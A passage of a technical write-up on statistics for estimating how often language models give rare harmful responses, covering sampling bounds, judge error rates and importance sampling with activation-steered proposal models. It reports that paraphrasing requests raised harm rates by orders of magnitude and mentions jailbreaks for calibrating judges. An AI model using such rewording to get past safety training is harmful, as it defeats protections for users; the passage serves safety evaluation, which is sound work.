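So the test needs several times more samples than the number of uses it covers. Ten thousand clean samples support a claim of "at most a 10% chance of any harm" for only about 350 uses. A developer who can tolerate a few harmful responses can instead set a limit m on the expected number of them in N uses. Then p₀ = m/N, and the test needs about 3N/m clean samples.

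For a prompt with millions of uses, plain sampling at this scale is rarely affordable, which is the main reason to use importance sampling.

### Stopping at the first harmful response

It is tempting to sample until the first harmful response and then report 1/n. If that response is number T, then T follows the geometric distribution, P(T = t) = (1 − p)^(t−1) × p. The average report is

the sum over t of (1/t) × (1 − p)^(t−1) × p = −p ln(p)/(1 − p)

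At p = 0.001, the average report is about 0.0069, nearly seven times the true value, while the median is only 0.0014. The average is so high because some runs happen to produce a harmful response early, which leads to a very large report. About 10% of runs end within the first 100 responses and give a report of 1% or more. The average overstates the true value more as harm gets rarer, and at one in a million it is nearly fourteen times too high.

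Inverse sampling corrects this. The evaluator chooses a number k of harmful responses in advance, with k at least 2, and samples until the k-th one appears. If that takes T responses in total, the estimate is (k − 1)/(T − 1). This is the harmful share of all responses except the last, which is excluded because the stopping rule guarantees that it is harmful.

The average estimate is exactly p. The probability that T = t is C(t−1, k−1) × p^k × (1 − p)^(t−k), and multiplying it by the estimate, (k − 1)/(t − 1), turns C(t−1, k−1) into C(t−2, k−2). The product is p times the probability that the (k−1)-th harmful response is response number t − 1, and these probabilities add up to 1 over all t.

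Inverse sampling suits rare harm because k sets the relative precision, whatever the value of p. Stopping at about k = 17 harmful responses gives a margin of roughly 50%. However, the number of samples needed is unpredictable. It averages k/p, so a prompt with p = 0.0001 takes about 170,000 samples, and the test would never end for a prompt that never yields harm. In practice, the evaluator needs to cap the number of samples.

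A run that stopped at the first harmful response still gives valid bounds on the probability of a harmful response. If that response was number t, the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(t−1)), which is the zero-failure bound for the t − 1 clean responses before it. The 95% lower bound is 1 − 0.95^(1/t). For t = 1,000, the bounds are 0.30% and 0.005%, so the upper bound is nearly sixty times the lower.

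### Checking results during the test

An evaluator can check after every response and stop at any point before the first harmful one without invalidating the zero-failure bound. The bound can fall below the true p only if the run stays clean long enough that (1 − p)^n is below δ, and the chance of such a run is below δ.

Extending a test after seeing a harmful response, in the hope of a better result, raises the error rate. In the test for p₀ = 0.001, suppose the evaluator draws 2,995 samples, finds one harmful response, and extends the test to 4,742 samples, the size that allows one harmful response. Either test alone has a 5% chance of passing a model with p = 0.001, but allowing this extension raises the chance to 7.6%. Further extensions raise it more. With unlimited sampling, an ordinary 95% interval will almost surely exclude the true value at some point.

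The simplest remedy is to schedule the checks in advance and divide the allowed error rate among them. With four checks at 1.25% each, the evaluator can stop at any check that gives a low enough bound. Ruling out a harmful-response rate of 0.001 then takes 4,380 samples with no harmful responses.

For checks at any time, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each n, that has a 95% chance of containing the true value at every n simultaneously. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction. It allows an error rate of δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) at sample n. These rates add up to δ, because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6. The interval at n is then

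x/n ± √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n))

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence to decide whether a model's error rate on one prompt is below a limit. Sampling stops once the whole confidence interval is above or below the limit.

Intervals of this form are a poor choice for rare harm. They allow for the variance of a fair coin, which is far larger than the variance of an event that happens once in a thousand tries. After 10,000 samples, the formula above still adds 3.4 percentage points, and ruling out a harm probability of 0.001 would take about 19 million samples with no harmful responses.

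A sequence based on the binomial likelihood does much better. Let A be the average of q^x × (1 − q)^(n−x) when q follows the Jeffreys prior. The interval at n contains every p for which

A / [p^x × (1 − p)^(n−x)] < 1/δ

At the true p, this ratio has an average of 1 for every n, and by Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The guarantee holds even if the prior is wrong. After 10,000 clean samples, the upper end of the interval is 0.082%, compared with 0.030% for the zero-failure bound. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 8,100 clean samples. With 10 harmful responses in 10,000, the interval runs from 0.02% to 0.28%, while the Clopper-Pearson interval for a fixed n runs from 0.05% to 0.18%. An evaluator who can commit to a sample size is better off doing so, because the interval is narrower.

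### Spreading samples over many prompts

An evaluator with thousands of prompts can't draw 30,000 samples for each. Broadwater and Broadwater tested whether a prompt's wording helps predict which clean prompts would fail with more sampling. They trained a classifier on the five-sample results, using features of the text and a numerical representation of its meaning, then used it to rank clean prompts it had not seen. For Qwen, 40.8% of the prompts in the top tenth failed in the 150-sample run, compared with 16.0% of all clean prompts. For Gemma, the figures were 7.1% and 3.8%.

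A much simpler rule worked almost as well. It ranks a prompt by how many of its 20 nearest neighbors in meaning failed in the shallow run. Either ranking helps find failures but is weak evidence of safety. Retesting the top tenth of Qwen's clean prompts found only a quarter of the hidden failures.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) adds a guarantee to predictions of this kind. It defines the time-to-unsafe-sampling T of a prompt as the number of responses up to and including the first unsafe one. If responses are independent, T is the geometric variable from above, with an average of 1/p. T is also defined when responses depend on earlier ones, as when an attacker keeps adjusting a request.

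They treat T like a survival time in medicine. When a clinical trial ends, some patients are still alive, so the researchers know only that these patients survived at least that long. Statisticians call such data censored. Likewise, a prompt with 500 clean responses has a T above 500 by an unknown amount. Leaving such prompts out, or treating 500 as the true value, would underestimate T.

The aim is a lower bound L for each new prompt such that T is at least L for 90% of new prompts. If p were known and responses were independent, the best choice for L would be about 0.105/p, or 1,054 responses at p = 0.0001. Since p isn't known, the method predicts L from the prompt:

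1. Sample a set of training prompts many times (500 responses each in the experiments) and train a model to predict the quantiles of T from the prompt. The predicted 10% quantile, for example, is the number of responses before which an unsafe one should have appeared in 10% of runs.
2. Take a separate set of calibration prompts and decide, before sampling, how many responses each may have.
3. For each quantile level, estimate how often an unsafe response arrives before the predicted quantile. Only prompts with a large enough allowance count, and each gets a weight of one divided by its chance of receiving that allowance.
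4. Choose the highest level at which the estimated rate is at most 10%, both there and at every lower level. If the model is too optimistic, this might be its 4% quantile.

A new prompt then needs only one call to the prediction model and no sampling.

The second step determines how noisy the bounds are. The naive approach draws each allowance at random without looking at the prompt. Prompts with a long predicted T then rarely get enough samples, and the few that do receive huge weights. Davidov and colleagues instead give each prompt either nothing or its full predicted quantile, up to a cap, because a partial allowance would not count in the third step. They choose each prompt's probability of being sampled to minimize the average weight within the total budget. Each probability below 1 is inversely proportional to the square root of the prompt's allowance. A prompt that needs 100 times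 as many samples is therefore a tenth as likely to be sampled, and uses ten times as much of the budget on average.

The guarantee holds for any language model, even if the predictions are bad, but bad predictions make the bounds less useful. The guaranteed coverage is somewhat below the target, by an amount that depends on the largest weight and the number of calibration prompts. With the settings of the main experiment (a largest weight of 2 and about 19,900 calibration prompts), the theorem guarantees coverage of about 86%, with 95% confidence.

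In that experiment, Llama 3.2 1B generated about 30 million completions of 99,442 half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for provoking toxic text, and a classifier labeled the completions. The optimized method came close to 90% coverage at every budget, and its bounds became higher, and so more informative, as the budget grew. The naive method's coverage was too low at small budgets, and the uncalibrated predictions were too cautious. In a simulation with known harm probabilities, most of them between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the uncalibrated predictions missed the 90% target, while the optimized method again came close to it. Llama 3.2 1B is a very small model, so the experiment is weak evidence about how informative the bounds would be for a large model that rarely produces unsafe text.

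The 90% is also an average over prompts, so the method would meet its target even if the bound always failed for the most dangerous tenth of prompts and never for the others. Davidov and colleagues warn that the guarantee doesn't carry over to a group of prompts selected for their high or low bounds. An operator who drops safety checks for the prompts with the highest bounds would be relying on the guarantee for such a group. The guarantee also assumes that new prompts come from the same population as the calibration prompts, but users' prompts change over time.

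## When repeated samples break the binomial assumptions

The binomial formulas assume that every response to a prompt has the same harm probability p, that responses are independent, and that the judge is always right. Tests of language models can break each of these assumptions. Correlated responses make the interval for p too narrow, but a larger sample can compensate. A shift in p or a biased judge is worse because no sample size can correct it.

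### Temperature and truncation

For a choice between two opening tokens, the effect of temperature has an exact formula. If the refusal token's logit is higher by g, the probability of the compliant token at temperature T is

1/(1 + e^(g/T))

With the gap of 6 from the earlier example, the probability of a compliant opening is 0.25% at temperature 1 but only 0.0006% at temperature 0.5. If a compliant opening always leads to harm and a refusal never does, an evaluator who draws 10,000 responses at temperature 0.5 has a 94% chance of seeing no harm, and can then report a 95% upper bound of 0.03%. That bound is correct for temperature 0.5, but the harm probability at temperature 1 is eight times as high as the bound.

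If the compliant token is the more likely one, g is negative and a higher temperature makes harm less likely. Whole responses have no simple formula, because temperature affects every token and each token depends on the earlier ones. The measured effects of temperature also vary. In a first set of tests on Gemma 3N E4B, Broadwater found that the failure rate rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at 1.0. In his later comparison of four models between temperatures 0 and 0.8, the failure rates of three hardly changed, and GPT-OSS-20B's fell from about 8% to about 3%. But most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures at temperature 0 were gibberish, so the fall is weak evidence about harm. An evaluator using plain sampling therefore has to test at the temperature the deployed system uses, although tree search can give bounds for several temperatures at once.

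Truncation can reduce a small p to zero. In the two-token example, the refusal token has a probability of 99.75% at temperature 1. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 would keep only that token, so the harmful response could never occur. A run of any length with no harmful responses would then correctly reflect this system's p, but it would be no evidence about a system that samples from all tokens. Truncation can also raise p. If refusal has a probability of 60%, compliance 25%, and harmless openings share the other 15%, a threshold of 0.8 keeps only refusal and compliance. The probability of compliance then rises to 25/85, or about 29%.

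Erik Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* measured how often a model's decision changes with the temperature and the seed, the number that initializes random sampling. He gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures from 0 to 1 and five seeds at each. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled the 70,080 responses as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests got more than one label across their 20 responses. The average was 24.9%, which fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal.

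Changes of label at a fixed temperature are consistent with the binomial model. If p is 0.1, five independent responses will include both harmful and harmless ones 41% of the time. In Larsen's data, the share of requests with mixed labels at a single temperature rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at 1.0, but the share of fully compliant responses was lowest at temperature 1.0, where it was 3.0%. Larsen suspects this is because sampling at higher temperatures produced less coherent text. The two-token formula suggests another possible reason, which is that a higher temperature moves p towards one half, so a prompt that always got compliance will sometimes get a refusal.

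Many of the unstable prompts, those for which fewer than 80% of responses received the same label, were not especially dangerous. In an exploratory breakdown by topic, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests.

Pooling responses from several temperatures violates the binomial assumption that every response has the same probability p of being harmful. The harmful share then estimates the average of p over the pooled samples. With equal numbers of samples at temperatures 0.5, 0.7 and 1, this average is 0.09% in the two-token example, about a third of the value at temperature 1. The binomial interval around the average is wide enough, if anything slightly too wide, but the average describes a mixture of settings that probably no deployed system uses.

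### Rewording the prompt

Changing the wording can move p even further than changing the temperature. Angell and colleagues asked the language model Grok-3 for 25 paraphrases of each StrongREJECT prompt, without asking it to make them more effective. It refused for four prompts on biological risks, which left 309. They then estimated the harm probability of every version and found shifts of several orders of magnitude. These are their estimates for two of the prompts:

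| Prompt | Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Phi-4 | 1 in 200 billion | 0.15% |
| A | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7 million | 0.14% |
| A | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| B | Phi-4 | 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
| B | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
| B | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

The exact ratios are not very reliable. The estimates come from importance sampling, which draws responses from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweights them. A value such as 1 in 200 billion, or zero, probably means this sampling produced almost no relevant responses. Choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates also exaggerates the contrast.

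However, plain sampling confirmed that the shifts were large. Angell and colleagues took 100 of the prompts and drew 100 responses to each prompt's original wording and 100 to its worst paraphrase. The share of prompts with at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. A prompt needs a harm probability of about 0.7% to have an even chance of producing at least one harmful response in 100, so many of the worst paraphrases must have had harm probabilities of around 1% or more.

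An evaluator who varies the wording during a run estimates the average harm probability across the wordings, and a single wording with a high probability can account for most of that average. If one of 25 paraphrases has a harm probability of 28% and the others are close to zero, the average is about 1.1%, which doesn't match the probability for any of the 25.

### Copies, caches and model updates

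Even with a constant p, n responses can carry less information than n independent ones. Suppose p is 0.001 and an evaluator collects 3,000 responses, but the system drew only 300 and returned each one ten times. The chance that none is harmful is then 0.999^300, or 74%, rather than the 5% expected from 3,000 independent responses. If none is harmful, the evaluator who uses n = 3,000 in the zero-failure formula will report an upper bound of 0.1% on p, when the correct bound, from n = 300, is 1%.

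Greedy decoding is the extreme case, since in principle all n responses are identical. In practice they can differ. Servers process requests in batches, the batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Larsen compared the five responses to each prompt at temperature 0. All five were identical for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B. This variation doesn't help to estimate p at a higher temperature, because it comes from rounding and not from sampling tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

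If the software restarts its random draws from the same seed for every request, it will produce the same response each time at any temperature, apart from rounding differences. Published settings don't always show whether this happened. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) lists a seed of 0 for an experiment in which Llama 2 answered each of 50 requests 100 times. Readers can tell that the responses varied only from the results, in which the paper's simplest judge flagged none of the 50 requests after one response and all of them after 100.

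Repeated samples can also be copies because some software between the evaluator and the model caches each response and returns it when the same request arrives again. Prompt caching doesn't cause this, since it only reuses the computation on the prompt and the model still generates a new response.

Samples can also come from different versions of the model. If the provider replaces the model after 6,000 of 10,000 clean responses, only the last 4,000 come from the current version, and the 95% upper bound on that version's harmful-response rate is 0.075% instead of 0.03%. An evaluator who doesn't know about the update will report 0.03%.

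### The design effect

Dependence between responses is usually partial. Responses from the same server or the same hour might resemble one another without being copies. Suppose the n responses fall into groups of m, the groups are independent, and any two labels within a group have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the estimate x/n is then

p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. It comes from summing the m variances and m(m − 1) covariances within a group, where each covariance is ρ times the variance. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent responses that would give an equally precise estimate of p.

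For rare harm, ρ has a simple interpretation. Once one response in a group is harmful, the chance that another given response in that group is harmful is p + ρ(1 − p), which is close to ρ. A correlation of 0.05 therefore means that a harmful response raises the chance for its neighbors from almost nothing to 5%. In large groups, even that is costly. Here is the effect on 10,000 clean responses in 100 groups of 100:

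| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 5,025 | 0.06% |
| 0.05 | 5.95 | 1,681 | 0.18% |
| 0.2 | 20.8 | 481 | 0.62% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 3% |

The bounds are approximate because the chance of a clean run depends on more than the correlation between pairs. A cruder method is valid whenever the groups are independent and alike. The evaluator counts a group as a failure if it contains any harmful response, then applies the zero-failure bound to the number of groups. The chance that a group contains harm is at least p, so a bound on that chance is also a bound on p. This method doesn't require knowing ρ, but its bound is loose, at 2.95% for 100 clean groups.

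The evaluator can't estimate ρ from a clean run, since all its labels are zero. When a run contains a fair number of harmful responses, the evaluator can resample whole groups with replacement thousands of times and measure how much the estimate varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this in a study of peer review. Its data were pairs of items from different reviewers. Pairs from the same paper were likely to be related, so each round of resampling drew whole papers.

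Preventing dependence between samples takes less work than correcting for it. An evaluator can request a dated model version, switch off response caching, use a new seed for each request, and spread the requests over several days. It also helps to send, throughout the run, a control prompt that the model answers in one of two ways about equally often. After many model updates, the evaluator would notice a change in that proportion long before a change in the rate of harmful responses, because harmful responses are rare.

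Counting identical responses is a useful check, but a match doesn't prove a fault on its own. If a model gives the same one-line refusal 60% of the time, at least 36% of independent pairs will match. A long answer that recurs word for word at temperature 1 is much more suspicious. Matches that cluster in time are too, because independent responses from an unchanged model should match equally often whether the requests were a second or an hour apart.

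Deleting duplicate responses would be a mistake, because how often the model refuses is part of what the evaluator is measuring. If 9,000 of 10,000 independent responses are the same refusal and 10 are harmful, keeping only one copy of the refusal would raise the estimate from 0.1% to about 1%.

### False alarms set a floor

Suppose the responses are independent and p is constant, but the judge makes mistakes. Let s be the share of harmful responses that it flags and f the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. The flagged share is then, on average,

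s × p + f × (1 − p)

Even if p is zero, the flagged share equals f, the judge's false alarm rate. With p = 0.0001, a judge that never misses harm, and one false alarm per 1,000 harmless responses, the flagged share is about 0.0011. Ten thousand responses would give about 11 flags, and only one, or 9%, would be on a harmful response. The estimate of p is 11 times too high, even though the judge is right about 99.9% of harmless responses.

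Even with 100,000 responses and 110 flags, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 0.09% to 0.13%, far above the true 0.01%.

### How far judges disagree

Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each of 50 AdvBench requests, in their original wording, at temperature 0.8, and applied three judges. A keyword rule, which flags any response that contains none of a list of refusal phrases, flagged at least one response for all 50 requests. A trained classifier flagged at least one for 80% of requests, and the language model Qwen3-30B, following StrongREJECT's scoring instructions, for 50%. An informal manual review gave about 42%. These figures are shares of requests with at least one flagged response, not estimates of p, but they show that the choice of judge can double the result for the same model and requests.

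The keyword rule made errors because it flagged some incoherent responses that merely contained words from the request. Nguyen and colleagues found a larger gap when they tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu. The keyword rule counted 96.0% of cases as successes, while Qwen3-30B counted 2.7%. They reviewed 50 responses from one model and found that in 31 of them the model had only translated the request back into English.

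The gap is smaller between two language models with the same instructions, but it still matters. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label about 35,000 responses, and they agreed on 89.1%. Llama labeled 5.6% as compliance and Claude labeled 8.3%, so the estimated rate was about 50% higher with Claude as the judge. Claude also sometimes gave identical responses different labels. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses at temperature 0 for 154 prompts, and Claude, running at its default temperature of 1.0, labeled the copies inconsistently for 9 of those prompts. Running the judge at temperature 0 should remove most of this variation, but the judge can then make the same mistake every time.

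### Correcting for known error rates

If s and f are known, solving the formula for the flagged share gives p:

p = (flagged share − f)/(s − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper. In the example, the estimator gives (0.0011 − 0.001)/(1 − 0.001), or 0.0001, which is the correct rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) states that the estimate is unbiased when the error rates are known. The judge also has to do better than chance, meaning that s is greater than f.

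*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states that the correction becomes unstable when s − f is small. When harm is rare, the correction is unreliable even with an excellent judge, because its numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. Even if f is known to be exactly 0.001, measuring p = 0.0001 to within 50% takes about 1.7 million samples, compared with 154,000 for a perfect judge, because random variation in the number of false alarms adds noise to the estimate.

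In practice, f has to be estimated from responses that people have labeled. If the judge raises 10 false alarms on 10,000 harmless responses, the 95% interval for f runs from 0.048% to 0.18%. Subtracting these values from a flagged share of 0.11% gives anything from 0.06% to a negative number. Calibration sets are often far smaller. The one in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had 94 negative cases with 3 false alarms, which leaves f between about 0.7% and 9%. That precision may be enough for a common event but not for one that happens once in 10,000 responses.

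A judge's error rates measured on one model may also be wrong for another. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) compared two widely used judges on 5.27 million responses. The gap between the judges' results reached 25% for particular attacks and 24% across models, even though the models in one comparison all derived from Mistral 7B. The paper recommends checking about 100 labels by hand for every new attack or defense. This would expose a judge that fails badly, but a judge that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless responses would make no errors on a sample of 100 such responses about 90% of the time.

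PPI++ is an alternative that starts from the share of harmful responses in a random sample that people have labeled. It then adjusts that share by a multiple of the difference between the share the judge flags in the full set and the share it flags in the sample. It doesn't need separate estimates of s and f. But if p is 0.0001, a labeled sample of 1,000 responses will usually contain no harmful ones, which leaves little data for estimating p.

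### Reading the flagged responses

When harm is rare, it is usually better for people to read every flagged response. In the example, this means reading about 11 of the 10,000 responses. The evaluator then uses the number of confirmed harmful responses as x, and the binomial intervals apply again, provided the readers are right. Beyer and colleagues also recommend screening for false positives by hand where possible, and note that human judges may produce false positives too.

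Reading the flagged responses doesn't reveal harm that the judge missed. The confirmed share therefore estimates s × p, and the evaluator has to divide the upper bound by s, as with a clean run. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents that carry out transactions, argues that without independent human labels, a judge's report of zero failures can't put any bound on the true failure rate. That is right if s is unknown, because a judge that never flags anything also reports zero.

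Measuring s requires harmful responses, which a well-behaved model rarely produces. An evaluator can generate them with a jailbreak or with a model that has no safety training, then count how many the judge flags. This gives only a rough estimate of s, because the model's own rare failures may look different. For example, a response that opens with a refusal and then gives the harmful information may be harder for the judge to detect than one that complies from the start.

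## Importance sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

With plain sampling, nearly every response is a refusal. If p is one in a million, reducing the standard deviation of the estimate to 1% of p takes 10 billion samples, as Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn calculate in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*.

Importance sampling can reduce that number enormously. The evaluator samples from a different model, the proposal, which gives harmful responses more often, and then corrects for the difference. The prompt stays fixed throughout. (Wu and Hilton, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), apply the same idea to randomly drawn prompts.)

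### The estimator

Write P(y) for the probability that the model under test gives the response y, and q(y) for the probability that the proposal gives it. The importance weight of y is

w(y) = P(y)/q(y)

Suppose the model under test gives a certain harmful response once in a million draws and the proposal gives it once in a hundred. The proposal produces it 10,000 times too often, so each appearance should count as one ten-thousandth of a harmful response. With H(y) for the judge's label, the estimate from n proposal responses is

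p̂ = [w(y₁)H(y₁) + … + w(yₙ)H(yₙ)]/n

This estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many runs is p. The average of a single term is

the sum over y of q(y) × [P(y)/q(y)] × H(y) = the sum over y of P(y)H(y) = p

The q(y) cancels, so the result holds whether the proposal is good or bad, as long as q(y) is above zero for every harmful response that the model under test can give (the support condition). If the proposal can never produce some harmful response, the sum leaves it out and the estimate is too low on average. Angell and colleagues require the proposal to be able to produce every response the original model can. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) points out that the weaker condition is enough, because harmless responses add nothing to the sum.

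Importance sampling requires the proposal model to give positive probability to every harmful response the target model could produce. Language models almost always meet this condition because softmax gives every token a positive probability, but top-p or top-k sampling from the proposal can break it by setting some of those probabilities to zero. Even when the condition holds, the estimate can be poor, because a response with probability 10⁻³⁰ under the proposal satisfies it but will practically never be sampled.

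To compute a weight, the evaluator runs the finished response through both models and multiplies the ratios of their token probabilities. These probabilities must be calculated after applying any temperature and truncation. Small differences compound, so if each of 100 tokens is 5% more likely under the proposal, the whole response is about 130 times as likely.

### Variance and the ideal proposal

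An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one run. The variance of a single term is the average of its square minus the square of its average:

σ² = [the sum over y of P(y)²H(y)/q(y)] − p²

The variance of p̂ is σ²/n, and σ² is large if the proposal rarely gives some harmful response that is fairly common among the tested model's harmful responses.

The ideal proposal is q*(y) = P(y)H(y)/p, which is the model under test restricted to its harmful responses. Every weight is then exactly p, so the variance is zero and one sample would give the right answer. But the formula contains p, the number the evaluator is trying to find. Drawing from the original model and keeping only the harmful responses would produce samples from q*, but each one takes 1/p draws on average, which is as slow as plain sampling. Generating from q* one token at a time doesn't help either, because it requires knowing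 how likely each possible opening is to lead to a harmful response. Before the first token, that probability is p itself, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

Yang and colleagues also split the variance into two parts, which makes it easier to see what a practical proposal needs. Let r be the probability that a response from the proposal is harmful. Let V be the variance of the weights among its harmful responses, divided by the square of their mean. Then

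σ² = p² × [(1 − r)/r + V/r]

Making harmful responses more common shrinks the first part. The second part is zero only if the proposal raises the probability of every harmful response by the same factor.

### A proposal that works and one that fails

If p = 0.0001 and the proposal is harmful 20% of the time, with equal weights on all harmful responses, each weight is 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. V is zero, so σ² is 4p², or 4 × 10⁻⁸. The variance of one plain sample is p(1 − p), or about 10⁻⁴, which is 2,500 times as large. With 500 samples from the proposal, the relative standard deviation is about 9%. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million samples to match it.

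Now suppose that half of the harmful probability comes from responses that comply at once, and the other half from responses that open with a refusal and then give the information anyway. The proposal hardly ever opens with a refusal, so it almost never produces the late compliance:

| | Immediate compliance | Late compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the model under test | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
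| Probability under the proposal | 0.2 | 0.000001 |
| Importance weight | 0.00025 | 50 |

In 99.95% of runs, none of the 500 samples will show late compliance. About 100 will be harmful responses with a weight of 0.00025 each, so the estimate will be about 0.00005, half the true value. An evaluator who computes a 95% interval from the spread of the sampled terms will get roughly 0.000041 to 0.000059, which is well below the true value, and will see no sign of the problem in the data.

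In the other 0.05% of runs, a late compliance turns up, and its weight of 50 pushes the estimate to about 0.1, a thousand times too high. The estimator is unbiased only because of those few runs. Its variance per sample is 0.0025, 25 times that of plain sampling. Owen (2018) warns in his lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

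### How Angell and colleagues build the proposal

The proposal should misbehave in the same ways as the model under test, only more often, so Angell and colleagues start from that model. They create altered versions of it with activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activations while it generates text. A strength setting controls how far each version departs from the original. Raising the strength makes harmful responses more common but also makes the importance weights more uneven.

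Two further settings keep the proposal closer to the original model. One is a mixing share α. At each token, the proposal's distribution is α times the original model's plus 1 − α times the altered model's. This guarantees the support condition, but the guarantee is weak because the mixing is repeated at every token. With α = 0.1 and a response of 100 tokens, a weight could in principle be as large as 10¹⁰⁰. Choosing between the two models once per response would be safer, since no weight could then exceed 1/α and the variance could be at most p/α. Even then, in the example above with α = 0.1, a late compliance would appear in only about 0.3% of runs with 500 samples.

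The other setting is the point at which sampling switches from the altered model to the original. The altered model writes the first few tokens and the original model writes the rest. The probabilities of tokens after the switch cancel in the weight, so the weight depends only on the opening. This suits prompts where the opening determines whether the model refuses or complies. It is less suited to cases where the model complies late, after an opening that the altered model avoids.

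To choose the settings, the team adapted the cross-entropy method, which de Boer, Kroese and colleagues explain in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*. The method looks for the proposal closest to the ideal q*, and measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(q*, q) = the average of ln[q*(y)/q(y)] over responses y drawn from q*

Only the −ln q(y) part depends on the proposal. Minimizing the divergence therefore means maximizing the sum over y of P(y)H(y) ln q(y), which rewards proposals that give a high probability to the harmful responses the original model is most likely to give. Nobody can compute that sum exactly, but importance sampling can estimate it too:

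1. Draw responses to a tenth of the prompts, with randomly chosen settings for each response.
2. Judge the responses and compute an importance weight for each harmful one.
3. For every combination of settings on a grid, compute the weighted sum of ln q(y) over the harmful responses. This needs only the probabilities of existing responses, so there is no new sampling.
4. Pick the combination with the highest sum and use it for every prompt.

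The method's weak point is its third step, which can only use harmful responses that the first step produced. If none of the random settings leads to late compliance, the search won't penalize a proposal that misses it. Yang and colleagues add that collecting harmful examples can itself be a rare-event problem when the behavior is rare enough. Using the same settings for every prompt is also a compromise, because a proposal that suits most prompts may miss the main way the model reaches a harmful response to a particular prompt.

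### Tests against 10,000 plain samples

Angell and colleagues tested the method on the 313 StrongREJECT prompts and the five models from their repeated-sampling experiment. They drew 1,000 responses per prompt from the chosen proposal, and the resulting estimates mostly agreed with plain sampling estimates from 10,000 responses. At equal sample sizes, importance sampling came closer to the 10,000-sample values than plain sampling did. With 500 samples, it also gave a nonzero estimate for many more prompts than plain sampling did with 1,000. They conclude that importance sampling matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around 0.0001.

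For every model, the proposal settings from the cross-entropy search gave a lower mean squared error than the other steering strengths in the comparison.

A second set of tests measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). The prompts were harmless but leading. One asked about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, which doesn't exist. The tests used 20 prompts for each trait and two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and a response counted as showing the trait if both scores were at least 50. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination on these prompts.

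These results are good evidence for probabilities of about 0.001 and above. At 0.0001 they are weaker evidence, because 10,000 plain samples contain one harmful response on average. A count of one gives a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.0000025 to 0.00056, so an estimate could agree with plain sampling on a single prompt and still be far off.

Averaging over many prompts would normally reduce this noise, but Angell and colleagues biased the comparison by leaving out every prompt with a brute-force estimate of zero. Among prompts with p = 0.0001, this removes 37%, and the brute-force estimates for the rest average 0.00016. Among prompts with p = 0.00001, it removes 90%, and the rest have brute-force estimates of at least 0.0001, ten times the true value, so a correct importance-sampling estimate would look far too low. The exclusion also removes any prompt with a substantial importance-sampling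 estimate but no harmful answers in 10,000 plain samples, which would have been a useful warning. Going by the earlier counts, the exclusion removes about 73% of the prompts for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size (ESS) is the most common diagnostic for uneven weights. Elvira (2018) explains that it involves a ratio of variances between plain Monte Carlo and importance sampling. In practice, evaluators usually compute it from the weights. For a harm probability, the relevant weights are those of the harmful responses:

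ESS = (sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights)

If 100 harmful responses have equal weights, the ESS is 100, but it is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than all the others combined. The estimated relative standard deviation of p̂ is √(1/ESS − 1/n), which is the formula for plain sampling with the ESS in place of the number of harmful responses. A margin of plus or minus 50% requires an ESS of about 15.

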